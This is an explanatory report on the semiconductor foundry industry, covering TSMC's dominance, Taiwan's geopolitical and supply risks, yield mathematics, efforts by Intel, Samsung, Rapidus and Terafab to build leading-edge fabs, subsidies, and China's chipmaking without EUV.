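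TSMC had foundry sales of $122.5 billion in 2025, almost ten times the $12.6 billion of Samsung, the runner-up, according to Focus Taiwan. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an essay from early 2026, puts TSMC's planned investment for the year at $52 billion to $56 billion, more than four times Samsung's 2025 foundry sales. Samsung can afford to keep competing because it also sells memory and phones, and Intel can because it sells its own processors. A company with only a small foundry business probably could not.

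The first foundry with a good new process can also charge high prices, since customers who want the best chip have no alternative. A few years later, it has paid off its machines and can sell the same wafers for much less. A rival that arrives late has to match those lower prices while it is still paying for its own machines.

### Why customers don't switch

A foundry can fill such expensive fabs partly because it makes chips for many companies. When one customer has a bad year, another can use the machines. ICLE, a law and economics centre, argues in a white paper that this is why independent foundries replaced firms that made only their own chips.

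Those customers could support a second foundry, but a chip designed for TSMC's process cannot be made in Samsung's fab without extensive redesign, because the transistors, wiring rules and ready-made circuit blocks all differ. According to Stratechery, getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, and the chip is a small part of the cost of the finished system. Nvidia would save little by choosing a cheaper foundry and could lose a product generation if the new process fell short. So each customer stays with TSMC, and its rivals don't get the volume they need to improve.

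Intel has had particular trouble with this. It was outside the ten largest foundries in the third quarter of 2025, and despite reports of orders from Apple and Nvidia, Lapedus expected its foundry business to keep losing money (*TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*). In June 2026, TSMC's chief executive called Samsung's goal of catching up within ten years "totally a pipe dream" and said the goal was already twenty years old (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

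Concentration may reduce the number of chips the world makes. TSMC's investment was flat or falling in 2023 and 2024, just as demand for AI chips took off. Stratechery argues that this was rational. A foundry's costs are mostly fixed, so TSMC loses a lot of money on an empty fab, while a shortage mainly hurts its customers. On this view, TSMC will build faster only when it fears losing business to a rival, so its customers should pay to make Samsung or Intel a serious competitor.

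The incentive exists, but competition would take time to work. Customers have been short of chips throughout 2026, which is about the best opportunity a second foundry could hope for, yet Samsung still lost market share. Money from customers would help Samsung but would not solve its yield problem.

### Why Taiwan?

The dominant foundry is Taiwanese in large part because of government support. In 1976 a state laboratory licensed chip technology from the American company RCA and sent engineers there to learn it, and in 1980 the government opened a science park at Hsinchu. In 1987 it provided about half of the capital for TSMC, whose founder, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments. Chang promised that TSMC would never sell chips of its own design, so customers could hand over their designs without helping a competitor, which they could not do with Intel or Samsung.

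Taiwan also had many well-trained engineers who worked for less than Americans did, including some who had returned from Silicon Valley. Suppliers of chemicals, parts and maintenance then settled near the fabs, along with packaging and testing companies. When a machine breaks down at night, someone who can repair it often lives nearby. Wei also points to makers of AI servers, such as Hon Hai and Wistron. These companies give Taiwan an advantage in AI hardware generally, but their factories could get chips from elsewhere.

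TSMC keeps its newest work in Taiwan, making N2 wafers in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung and developing new processes at a research centre in Hsinchu. Its American fabs are at least one node behind, and in early 2026 they still relied on Taiwan for packaging.

### Earthquakes and missing inputs

Taiwan lies where two tectonic plates meet. In 1999 a severe earthquake cut off power to Hsinchu and stopped its fabs for days. The industry has since become much better prepared. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its tools running again within ten hours and reported no damage to its EUV machines. It estimated the loss at about NT$3 billion (less than $100 million). A smaller earthquake in January 2025, closer to its fabs in Tainan, cost it about NT$5.3 billion. Both losses were small for TSMC, but neither earthquake struck directly under its most important fabs.

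Fabs use helium, a by-product of natural gas, to cool wafers and find leaks in vacuum equipment. *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026) reports that Qatar supplied a third of the world's helium until the Iran war began on 28 February 2026 and shut down its main gas plant. Prices doubled within weeks. Taiwan looked especially vulnerable. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwanese chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

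Forecasts about helium supply differed sharply. In April, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) reported no immediate threat to chip production. By June, Kara (2026) wrote in *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* that East Asian fabs had nearly used up their 60-to-90-day helium reserves and would have to ration within another 90 days.

The optimists were right, at least about chips. Later in June TSMC expected no significant effect from the helium supply shock, and foundry revenue rose 13% in the third quarter. Higher prices account for some of that rise, but widespread stoppages would surely have shown up in the figures. *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* (Petroni and Orru) explains that chip companies use only about a quarter of the world's helium, and underground stores held more than a year of their consumption. Helium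 is also such a small part of a chip's cost that chipmakers could outbid almost everyone else. By July, the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

The helium shortage has not ended. China temporarily banned helium exports in July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*), and in October the US government classed the gas as a critical material (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). In November about 30% of the world's supply was still cut off (Marketplace, 2026, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*).

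Fabs cannot easily replace every input they lose. Purified helium from Texas is the same as purified helium from Qatar, but suppliers adjust each photoresist to a particular customer's process, so a fab that changed its resist would have to tune and test the affected steps again. After Japan restricted exports of chip materials to South Korea in 2019, Korean companies learned to make more of the ordinary ones, but Digital Today reports that they depend on Japan again for the most advanced.

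### What would a war cost?

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. A blockade could shut down the fabs without damaging them, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores only about two weeks' worth of liquefied natural gas, which generates a large part of its electricity. A blockade would also cut off chemicals and spare parts, and prevent finished chips from leaving by sea.

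Published estimates of the damage vary mostly because they measure different things:

- The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group considered only chips in 2021. They assumed that all Taiwanese foundries would stop for a year, and calculated that makers of electronic devices would lose $490 billion in revenue. If the foundries never reopened, replacing them would take at least three years and $350 billion.
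- The research firm Rhodium Group assumed in 2022 that a blockade would halt Taiwan's trade with the rest of the world. It estimated that this would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before any sanctions or knock-on effects. Chips accounted for most of that.
- Bloomberg Economics modelled both a blockade and a war in 2024. A blockade would reduce world output by 5% in the first year. A war that drew in the United States would reduce it by about 10%, or $10 trillion. Taiwan's economy would shrink by 40%, China's by almost 17% and America's by almost 7%. These figures include lost trade and financial panic as well as missing chips.

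These numbers rest on guesses about how governments and markets would behave, and none is a forecast. All three predate most of the AI boom. TSMC's sales grew by about 75% between 2023 and 2025, so the losses due to chips alone would probably be larger now.

### Does dependence on its chips protect Taiwan?

Many people believe that Taiwan's importance to the chip industry deters a Chinese attack, an idea that the journalist Craig Addison named the "silicon shield" in 2001. China's electronics industry needs Taiwanese chips, so destroying the fabs would badly damage China's own economy. China could not keep captured fabs running without foreign machines, parts and software support. The United States also has a strong reason to defend its main source of advanced chips. Some Taiwanese therefore dislike TSMC building fabs abroad.

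Two American scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, took the idea further in 2021. They proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded, so that China could not hope to capture them.

The main objection is that China's leaders want Taiwan for political reasons unrelated to chips, and they may accept enormous economic losses to get it. The shield also depends on China having something to lose, and American export controls already keep TSMC from making the best AI chips for Chinese customers. Stratechery warns that if AI gave the United States a decisive military advantage while China had no access to the chips behind it, China's best move might be to destroy TSMC with missiles, without invading. It concludes that the United States should let China buy from Nvidia and TSMC, so that China has its own reason to keep the fabs intact. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company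 Anthropic, opposes such sales and has compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Stratechery is probably right that a China without access to TSMC has less reason to spare it. It is less clear how much Taiwan's chip industry has contributed to peace so far, because China refrained from invading Taiwan for decades before TSMC became important, and it would lose much of its foreign trade in a war even if Taiwan made no chips.

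## Why is a leading fab so hard to copy?

Governments worried about Taiwan and customers short of chips have good reasons to pay for leading-edge fabs elsewhere, and several have tried. But a company that can afford the building and machines must still produce enough working chips to cover its costs, and even experienced chipmakers have lost years at this stage.

### The mathematics of yield

A process with a thousand steps leaves almost no room for error in each one. If each step succeeds on 99.9% of chips, and failures are independent, 37% of chips survive all thousand (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.99% per step, 90% survive. At 99%, about one chip in 23,000 does.

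Engineers usually count defects per area instead, because a large chip is a bigger target. Suppose that killer defects, the ones that break a circuit, land at random on the wafer. The share of chips without any is then:

Y = exp(−area × defect density)

We can see why by dividing the chip into many tiny squares, each with a very small chance of containing a defect. The chip works only if every square is clean, so we multiply the squares' chances of being clean, just as we multiplied the chances of success for the thousand steps.

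| Killer defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone processor | Yield of an 8 cm² AI processor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |

About 60 chips of 8 cm² fit on a wafer. At 0.1 defects per cm², 27 work, and at 0.5 only one does, although both wafers cost the same to make. Phone chips are much smaller, so a phone company could use the process with more defects. This is one reason phone chips tend to be the first products on a new node.

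A defect density of 0.1 per cm² is very low. Over a thousand process steps, each step can add on average only one killer defect per 10,000 cm² of silicon, or about one per fourteen wafers.

Actual yields are usually somewhat better than this formula predicts because defects tend to cluster, so several may hit the same chip and leave its neighbours intact. A common correction is Y = (1 + area × density / α)^−α, where a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α = 2, the large chip yields 51% at 0.1 defects per cm² and 11% at 0.5.

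Designers also include spare parts. Nvidia's H100 has 144 identical processing blocks but uses at most 132, so a defect in one block need not ruin the chip. If a chip could work despite any two defects, the simple formula would give a yield of 95% instead of 45% for the cleaner process, but only 24% for the dirtier one.

### How engineers lower the defect density

A new process starts with far too many defects, and engineers remove the causes one at a time. Some defects are random, such as flakes that fall from the wall of an etching chamber. Others are systematic, like an arrangement of wires that prints badly wherever it occurs. A chip without defects can still fail because its transistors switch too slowly or leak too much current.

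The tests at wafer sort provide the first clues. A ring of dead chips near the edge of the wafer suggests uneven etching or coating, and a failure at the same place in every exposure suggests a flaw in the mask. Engineers also compare wafers that went through different machines. If most of the bad ones passed through the same etcher, they take it apart. Memory circuits are especially useful because every cell has an address, so engineers know exactly where to cut the chip open and look with an electron microscope.

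Once engineers have a likely cause of a problem, they test it by processing some wafers with a change and some without. An advanced wafer takes months to finish, so they have time for only three or four full rounds a year. They can shorten the wait by running just the affected part of the process, but some problems appear only in finished chips.

The comparison can also take many wafers. Suppose a change raises the yield of the 8 cm² chip from 45% to 47%. Engineers need almost 10,000 chips with the change and as many without it, or more than 300 wafers in total, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month reaches that number in five hours, while a pilot line that starts 500 a month needs about 20 days. Inspection data are more sensitive than final yield, so many experiments can be smaller, but the large fab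 keeps its advantage and can run dozens of experiments at once.

Much of what engineers learn this way never reaches a manual. Intel, for example, spent decades following a policy called "Copy Exactly", under which each new fab reproduced the one where Intel had developed the process, down to details such as the plumbing. It did this because its engineers couldn't be sure which differences would hurt yield, and a rival with only the written recipe would know even less.

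### TSMC copies itself in Arizona

TSMC already knows how to build a leading fab, so its experience in the United States suggests how hard the job is even with that knowledge. The company announced the project in May 2020 as a single $12 billion fab that would start production in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that TSMC could not find enough skilled staff to install the equipment and that workers complained about safety and management. TSMC postponed full production to 2025 and moved the second fab from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. Wei, its chief executive, has also complained about permits. He said in early 2025 that TSMC had to help draw up 18,000 rules for the site at a cost of $35 million.

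In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American business said that yield at its Arizona fab was 4% better than at comparable sites in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*, so yield was not the problem. This is not very surprising, because TSMC had made chips of the same family in Taiwan since 2020, trained hundreds of American engineers there, and sent hundreds of experienced Taiwanese workers to Arizona.

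TSMC's *YED*, a job advertisement for the Arizona fab's yield department, gives the current schedule. The first fab began operating in the fourth quarter of 2024 with N5 and N4, about three and a half years after construction started. The second will make N3 wafers from the second half of 2027, and the third will make N2 and newer nodes by 2030. Focus Taiwan reported in January 2026 that TSMC had moved the second fab up from 2028 because American customers pressed for it.

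Even TSMC, which has made N3 chips in Taiwan since 2022, needs time to start production once a new building is ready. EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* relays a Nikkei report that machines were expected to start arriving at the company's second Arizona fab in the third quarter of 2026. Qualifying the production lines and raising output can then take up to a year, and possibly longer for advanced chips, because engineers have to transfer and check every step.

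TSMC's first Arizona fab now seems to be profitable. Borecraft's *TSMC's Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026) is a weak source, drafted with AI from other reports, but the trade-press headlines it lists support this. It also cites AMD's chief executive, who said chips from Arizona cost 5% to 20% more. Buyers of AI processors can easily afford that increase.

### Construction times

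TSMC built its first Japanese fab much faster than its Arizona one. Construction in Kumamoto began in April 2022 with crews working around the clock, and the building opened in February 2024. TrendForce reports that volume production started late that year "with good yield". The Kumamoto fab makes chips at much older nodes than the Arizona one, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but other data also suggest that the United States is a slow place to build.

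In *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), VerWey collected construction times for fabs built between 1990 and 2020. Exyte, a German company that builds fabs, has published more recent estimates.

| Place | VerWey, average for 1990–2020 | Exyte, recent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 19 months | – |
| South Korea | 20 months | – |
| Taiwan | 21 months | 19 months |
| Europe | 23 months (with the Middle East) | 34 months |
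| China | 23 months | – |
| United States | 24 months | 38 months |
| Southeast Asia | 26 months | 23 months (Singapore and Malaysia) |

The two columns don't measure quite the same thing, and fabs have become larger. Still, VerWey found that American projects had already slowed to an average of 30 months in the 2010s, while Taiwanese projects took about 21. Permits explain some of the difference. Taiwan also has construction crews that go from one fab to the next, whereas an American contractor may not have built one for years.

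### Intel and Samsung: enough money, too few good chips

Intel led the world in manufacturing until its 10 nm process. It had planned to ship 10 nm chips in 2016 but didn't ship them in quantity until 2019. Its engineers had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, when the usual target for a new node is about twice as many. They also introduced a new wiring metal, cobalt, and without EUV they needed up to five or six patterning steps for some layers. Yields stayed too low to sell the chips at a profit.

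Intel most likely struggled because it changed too much at once. When several new steps interact, engineers have trouble telling which one is making the chips fail. Lack of money doesn't explain the problem, since Intel spent more than $13 billion on research and development in 2018, over four times as much as TSMC (although Intel's figure includes designing its processors). The absence of EUV can't fully explain it either, because TSMC started volume production of a 7 nm process with similar density in 2018, also using only DUV.

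Intel's 18A process again combines two large changes. The gate now surrounds the transistor's channel on all sides, and the power wiring moves to the back of the wafer. This time Intel first tested the back-side wiring on an older transistor so that it could solve the two sets of problems separately. In August 2025, Reuters reported that only about 10% of the first 18A laptop processors were good enough to sell, a figure Intel disputed. In October, Intel's finance chief said yields were high enough to supply customers but not to earn a normal profit, and would probably reach the industry's usual level in 2027. Electrek (2026), an electric-vehicle news site, reported that the process was in volume production by April 2026.

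In June 2022, Samsung became the first company to start production of 3 nm chips with gate-all-around transistors. TSMC kept its older transistor design for its own 3 nm process, N3, started production six months later and won nearly all the large customers. Samsung has never published its yields, but Korean newspapers reported a yield of around 20% for the second version of its process in 2024. Samsung then had to leave its own processor out of its main phone for early 2025.

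Samsung seems to solve its manufacturing problems eventually. SemiWiki, a site for chip engineers, reports that Samsung has fixed its yield problems at 5 and 4 nm, years after losing customers over them. Its fab in Taylor, Texas, was due to open in 2024, but Samsung had too few orders to fill it and slowed the work. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips from Taylor. By December 2026 the fab had started trial production of Tesla's AI5 processor, according to *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机* (张, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial site.

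### Can a company buy the process instead?

GlobalFoundries successfully copied Samsung's 14 nm process. It licensed the process in 2014, after its own 14 nm process fell behind, and by 2017 it was using it to make AMD's main processors in New York State. Samsung was already running the process in volume and helped with the transfer.

GlobalFoundries then developed its own 7 nm process with engineers it had taken over from IBM, and had EUV machines on site, but it stopped in August 2018. Management said that the technology was on schedule, but that too few customers would pay for the billions of dollars of capacity it needed. Nobody can check the claim about the schedule, and a company that gives up has reason to blame the market rather than its engineers. But the financial argument is believable, because the company's owner, an Abu Dhabi state fund, had already invested more than $20 billion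 and GlobalFoundries was still losing money.

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, licensed a 2 nm process from IBM and sent about 150 engineers to New York to learn it. IBM no longer had factories of its own, so it had developed the process on a research line and never run it in volume. Rapidus therefore has to do most of the work of raising yield itself, with staff who mostly haven't worked at the leading edge before.

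Rapidus has moved quickly so far. Construction in Hokkaido began in September 2023, the first EUV machine arrived in December 2024, and in July 2025 the company showed working transistors from its pilot line. It plans volume production in 2027. The Japanese government intends to provide about ¥2.9 trillion ($19 billion) by March 2028, out of the roughly ¥5 trillion the project needs, while private investors have contributed far less.

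IBM had made a working transistor with this process by 2021, but that is an early milestone because a processor has billions of them. Outsiders can't judge how close Rapidus is until it publishes a yield for a large chip or delivers such chips to a paying customer. If its plan to handle wafers one at a time works, it would help improve yield, because a shorter cycle gives engineers more rounds of experiments each year.

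### Terafab

The most ambitious attempt is Terafab, which Elon Musk announced in March 2026 as a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX. He argued that existing chipmakers expand too slowly for his companies' needs. "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips," he said (Carlson and Grush, 2026, *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas*). He wants to make enough chips each year to use 100 to 200 gigawatts of power on Earth and a terawatt in space.

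SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Terafab was targeting 100,000 wafers a month at 2 nm, rising to a million. A million would be about 70% of TSMC's output across all nodes, by Electrek's estimate. Terafab has since told equipment makers it hopes to reach a million after 2032, with about 700,000 of those wafers for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*.

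Musk also wants logic, memory, masks, packaging and testing on one site, which 张 reports should cut a round of chip design to a few weeks, from six to nine months. A single site would save some shipping and queuing time. But a wafer takes months to pass through an advanced fab wherever the other facilities are, so finishing a round in weeks would require a very different kind of fab or much simpler chips.

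Intel joined Musk's Terafab project as foundry partner on 7 April 2026 (The Next Web, *Intel joins Musk's Terafab as foundry partner in $25B chip megaproject*, 2026). The main site is in Grimes County, Texas, where commissioners voted four to one in June to approve tax relief (Texas Border Business, *SpaceX's Proposed $55 Billion Terafab Project Moves Forward in Texas*). The Office of the Texas Governor puts the first phase at $16.8 billion and 3,000 jobs (*Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*, 2026). Manufacturing Dive reports that, according to state records, construction there should begin in 2026.

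A smaller research fab in Austin comes first. About 300 people work on it, according to Prior (2026), in *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla …*, which relays reporting by The Information. An ASML machine was due by the end of 2026, but the test line isn't ready, so delivery has slipped to early 2027. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* reported a later delivery, in mid-2027. Musk wants a first test chip in May or June 2027. That schedule looks very tight even if the machine arrives in early 2027, because an EUV machine takes months to reassemble.

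Terafab could move quickly because it doesn't have to invent a process. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* says the first stage should use Intel's 14A, the successor to 18A. Adrien Sánchez, an analyst at Yole Group, told EE Times that Terafab is probably "more an Intel fab expansion" with Musk's companies as the main customers. Terafab has also hired experienced people, including a manager who spent 18 years at Intel and ran fabs in Arizona (Zafar, 2026, *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager*).

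The owners will buy the chips themselves, so they can put up with poor yields for longer than an ordinary customer would. Musk's companies have also built other things quickly. xAI, now part of SpaceX, assembled its first large data centre in Memphis in 122 days. Musk says ASML and other suppliers are speeding up their shipments.

Terafab may be harder to build quickly than a data centre, which consists mostly of finished equipment that someone else has made to work. Musk is aiming for volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, with "big error bars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. That is about two years after construction is due to begin. TSMC took 32 months to reach that stage in Kumamoto, with a process it had run for years. Intel has not yet made 14A chips in volume, so Terafab's engineers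 may be learning the process at the same time as Intel's.

The machines are another problem. Sánchez says that ASML shipped 48 EUV systems in 2025, and that TSMC, Samsung and Intel have booked its output through 2027. Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, reports that demand should exceed supply in 2028 too. Terafab has told ASML that it may need up to 100 EUV machines by 2030, which is two years of ASML's 2025 output, and 张 reports that ASML has included hardly any of them in its own forecasts. (The article values the order at $40 billion, which assumes High-NA prices.)

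Tesla and SpaceX also have not settled how to divide the project's cost. Published figures have ranged from $25 billion in April to more than $100 billion, Musk's long-term figure in October. Electrek estimates that a 2 nm fab for 50,000 wafers a month costs about $28 billion. At that rate, the first-phase budget would buy capacity for 30,000 wafers a month, and capacity for the planned 300,000 logic wafers a month would cost almost $170 billion, not counting memory.

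*Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that suppliers and analysts doubt both the schedule and the demand. Tesla seems to have doubts too, since it is discussing with Intel whether Intel's existing fabs could make Tesla's chips if Terafab falls further behind. A modest output around 2030 seems achievable using Intel's process, but nothing built so far supports a million wafers a month in the early 2030s.

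### What have subsidies bought?

The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to support manufacturing and created a 25% tax credit, which Congress later raised to 35%. Japan has paid a larger share of the cost of individual fabs. The European Chips Act of 2023 aimed to mobilise €43 billion of public and private money and to double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The EU's auditors concluded in 2025 that the share would probably be less than 12%.

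| Project | Main public support | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | $6.6 billion | N4 in production, N3 due in 2027 |
| Intel, United States | $7.9 billion awarded in 2024; the government took a stake of about 10% in 2025 | 18A in production in Arizona; Ohio postponed to 2030 or later |
| Samsung, Taylor | $4.7 billion, plus $250 million from Texas | Trial production |
| TSMC, Kumamoto | ¥476 billion for the first fab | Older nodes in production, N3 due in a second fab in 2028 |
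| Rapidus, Hokkaido | About ¥2.9 trillion planned | Pilot line, volume production planned for 2027 |
| TSMC, Dresden | €5 billion | Older nodes planned, no leading-edge production |
| Intel, Magdeburg | About €10 billion offered | Cancelled in 2025 |
| Terafab, Texas | $30 million from Texas, plus local tax relief | Research fab unfinished |

The successful projects mostly belong to companies that already knew how to make the chips. Subsidies persuaded TSMC to build in places it would otherwise have avoided, which helps if the aim is to depend less on Taiwan. The subsidies probably added less to world output, because TSMC could have built some of the same capacity more cheaply at home. Europe offered Intel more than the United States gave TSMC in grants, but got nothing because Intel ran short of money and customers. The $30 million grant for Terafab is 0.2% of the first phase's cost and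 can hardly have affected the decision to build.

### Know-how or money?

One view is that know-how is the real barrier. Intel and Samsung had plenty of money, decades of experience and the same machines as TSMC, yet each lost years to a single difficult node. A newcomer should expect even more trouble. TSMC's success in Arizona also fits this view, because the company moved experienced people there along with the process.

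The opposite view is that know-how spreads well enough when someone pays for it. GlobalFoundries learned Samsung's process in about two years and later gave up, by its own account for lack of customers. Samsung's fab in Texas sat half-finished until Tesla placed an order. Arizona's delays came from staffing, labour disputes and permits, and TSMC was able to bring its second fab forward once customers pushed hard enough.

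The two barriers are hard to separate, because a fab with poor yields wins few customers and so lacks the production volume it needs to improve them. A rich and patient buyer can help by paying for bad wafers for a few years, as Tesla may end up doing for Samsung or Intel. But engineers would still have to wait more than a week for each wafer to finish, and then work out which of a thousand steps caused a fault.

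For a company new to the leading edge, know-how is probably the higher barrier, and 2028 seems too early to expect large volumes from either Rapidus or Terafab. China's SMIC faces a harder version of the same problem because it cannot buy EUV machines. TSMC already has the knowledge, so its constraints are construction time, machines and its own caution. TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) reports that TSMC has traditionally stopped adding capacity to a node once it reached its target, but is now adding more for N3. That decision will probably add more advanced chips to the world's supply in the next few years than all the newcomers together.

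## How far has China got without EUV machines?

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has no EUV machine and cannot legally buy one. But it has the support of a patient government and a large customer, Huawei, that cannot go to TSMC. With these advantages, SMIC has reached roughly the level TSMC reached between 2018 and 2020, and Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces a few per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia.

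### What China can't buy

WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* begins its timeline of American controls in May 2019. The early rules targeted Huawei and SMIC, but since October 2022 most have covered all of China.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | The US puts Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies need a licence to supply it |
| 2019 | The Dutch government holds back an EUV machine that SMIC had ordered from ASML |
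| 2020 | The US forbids foundries that use American tools to make Huawei's chips, and adds SMIC to the Entity List |
| October 2022 | The US restricts the best AI chips and the tools for advanced fabs |
| 2023–2024 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict more tools, including ASML's newer immersion machines |
| December 2024 | The US restricts HBM |
| November 2026 | The US restricts remote use of AI chips in other countries |

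The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to supply AI chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centre is. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, because smugglers have routed chips through some of them. Foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI processor.

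In December 2025 the US government loosened its rules on finished chips by deciding to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older processor with as much computing power as the H100 and more memory. American regulators require Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, but Beijing has told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, as Tom's Hardware reports. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, a personal newsletter, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Together, those chips have about two-thirds of the computing power of everything Huawei will make in 2026.

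### Fine lines from coarse light

SMIC can still use the immersion DUV machines it already owns. These machines print lines about 80 nm apart, measured from centre to centre. If a chip needs 20 nm wide trenches for its metal wires every 40 nm, the difficulty is putting the trenches close together, because chipmakers can already narrow a single trench.

The more obvious form of multipatterning is to expose the wafer twice:

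1. The fab covers the film with a hard mask, a tough layer that withstands etching, and prints every second trench on top.
2. It etches these trenches into the hard mask and strips off the resist.
3. It coats the wafer with new resist and prints the missing trenches halfway between the first ones.
4. It etches those as well, then transfers the whole pattern into the film below.

If the second exposure lands 3 nm to one side, the walls between the trenches are alternately 23 nm and 17 nm thick instead of 20 nm. If two exposures each have a typical overlay error of 3 nm relative to the layer below, and the errors are independent, their typical error relative to each other is 4.2 nm (3 × √2).

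Spacer patterning avoids part of this problem by doubling the lines without a second exposure:

1. The fab prints temporary ridges 80 nm apart and trims each to a width of 20 nm.
2. It deposits an even film, 20 nm thick, over the tops and sides of the ridges and the floor between them.
3. It etches straight down. This removes the film from the tops and the floor but leaves it standing against the sides.
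4. It dissolves the ridges. Each leaves behind two thin walls, called spacers, and the walls are now 40 nm apart.
5. It uses the walls as a mask to etch the layer below.

A fab can treat these walls as new ridges and repeat the process, which gives lines 20 nm apart. This quadrupling produces a half-pitch of 10 nm, finer than the 13 nm that a low-NA EUV machine prints in one exposure.

Spacers can form lines without EUV, but only long, parallel ones. A circuit needs lines that start and stop, so the fab has to cut them with further exposures. If the cuts are too close together to print at once, the fab has to divide them among several masks. It has to do the same with holes for vertical connections. The spacing can also be wrong without any overlay error. If the ridges are 2 nm too wide, the gaps between the finished walls alternate between 22 nm and 18 nm.

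ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip needs 34 lithography steps with DUV, against nine with EUV. If each of the 25 extra exposures brings a dozen steps of coating, etching, cleaning and measuring, the wafer needs 300 more steps. At ten steps a day, it spends another month in the fab, and engineers wait a month longer for the result of each experiment. If every step adds one killer defect per 10,000 cm², as in the earlier example of a very clean process, the yield of an 8 cm² processor falls from 45% to 35%, and it would fall further in a less experienced fab.

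### What SMIC can make

Much of what outsiders know about SMIC comes from teardowns, in which analysts cut open a phone's processor and measure its circuits under an electron microscope. In September 2023 TechInsights found that SMIC had made the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro with its 7 nm-class N+2 process. In December 2025 it found a chip made with a newer process, N+3, in another Huawei phone. TechInsights called N+3 a 5 nm-class process but said its features were substantially larger than those of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

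Epoch AI calls the same process 7 nm, but its estimate of transistor density is more useful than either name. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while N3P, the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin, fits 224 million. The next SMIC process, N+4, should reach about 137 million, roughly the density TSMC achieved with N5 in 2020, and is likely to appear in an AI chip in late 2028.

SMIC does not publish its yields. The Financial Times reported in early 2024 that they were less than a third of TSMC's at comparable nodes, and that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more. Yields have presumably improved since, but SemiAnalysis called them poor for SMIC's 7 nm-class chips in 2025 and said that phone processors, being smaller, made better business sense than AI chips.

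Epoch AI illustrates the problem with an assumed yield of 70% for a Huawei phone processor of 137 mm². At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² chips would work. This probably explains why Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has smaller logic dies than its predecessor, the 910C. The 950 has two of about 400 mm² each, while the 910C has two of about 665 mm² each. At Epoch AI's assumed defect density, the change would raise the yield per die from about 18% to 35%. Huawei could use larger dies in the 910C because TSMC made many of them. TSMC had sold Huawei about $500 million of wafers in 2024 through a shell company.

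### How many AI chips does Huawei make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and SemiAnalysis independently estimated 805,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, based on how much memory Huawei could get from each source. This estimate agrees with a Wall Street Journal report about Huawei's plans.

| Ascend model | Memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
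| 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Nvidia should sell 5.9 million chips in the same year, and its chips are much more powerful than Huawei's. To compare the totals, Epoch AI converts both into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated computing power. Huawei's chips come to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the estimate. The measure ignores software, where Nvidia is also ahead. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run.

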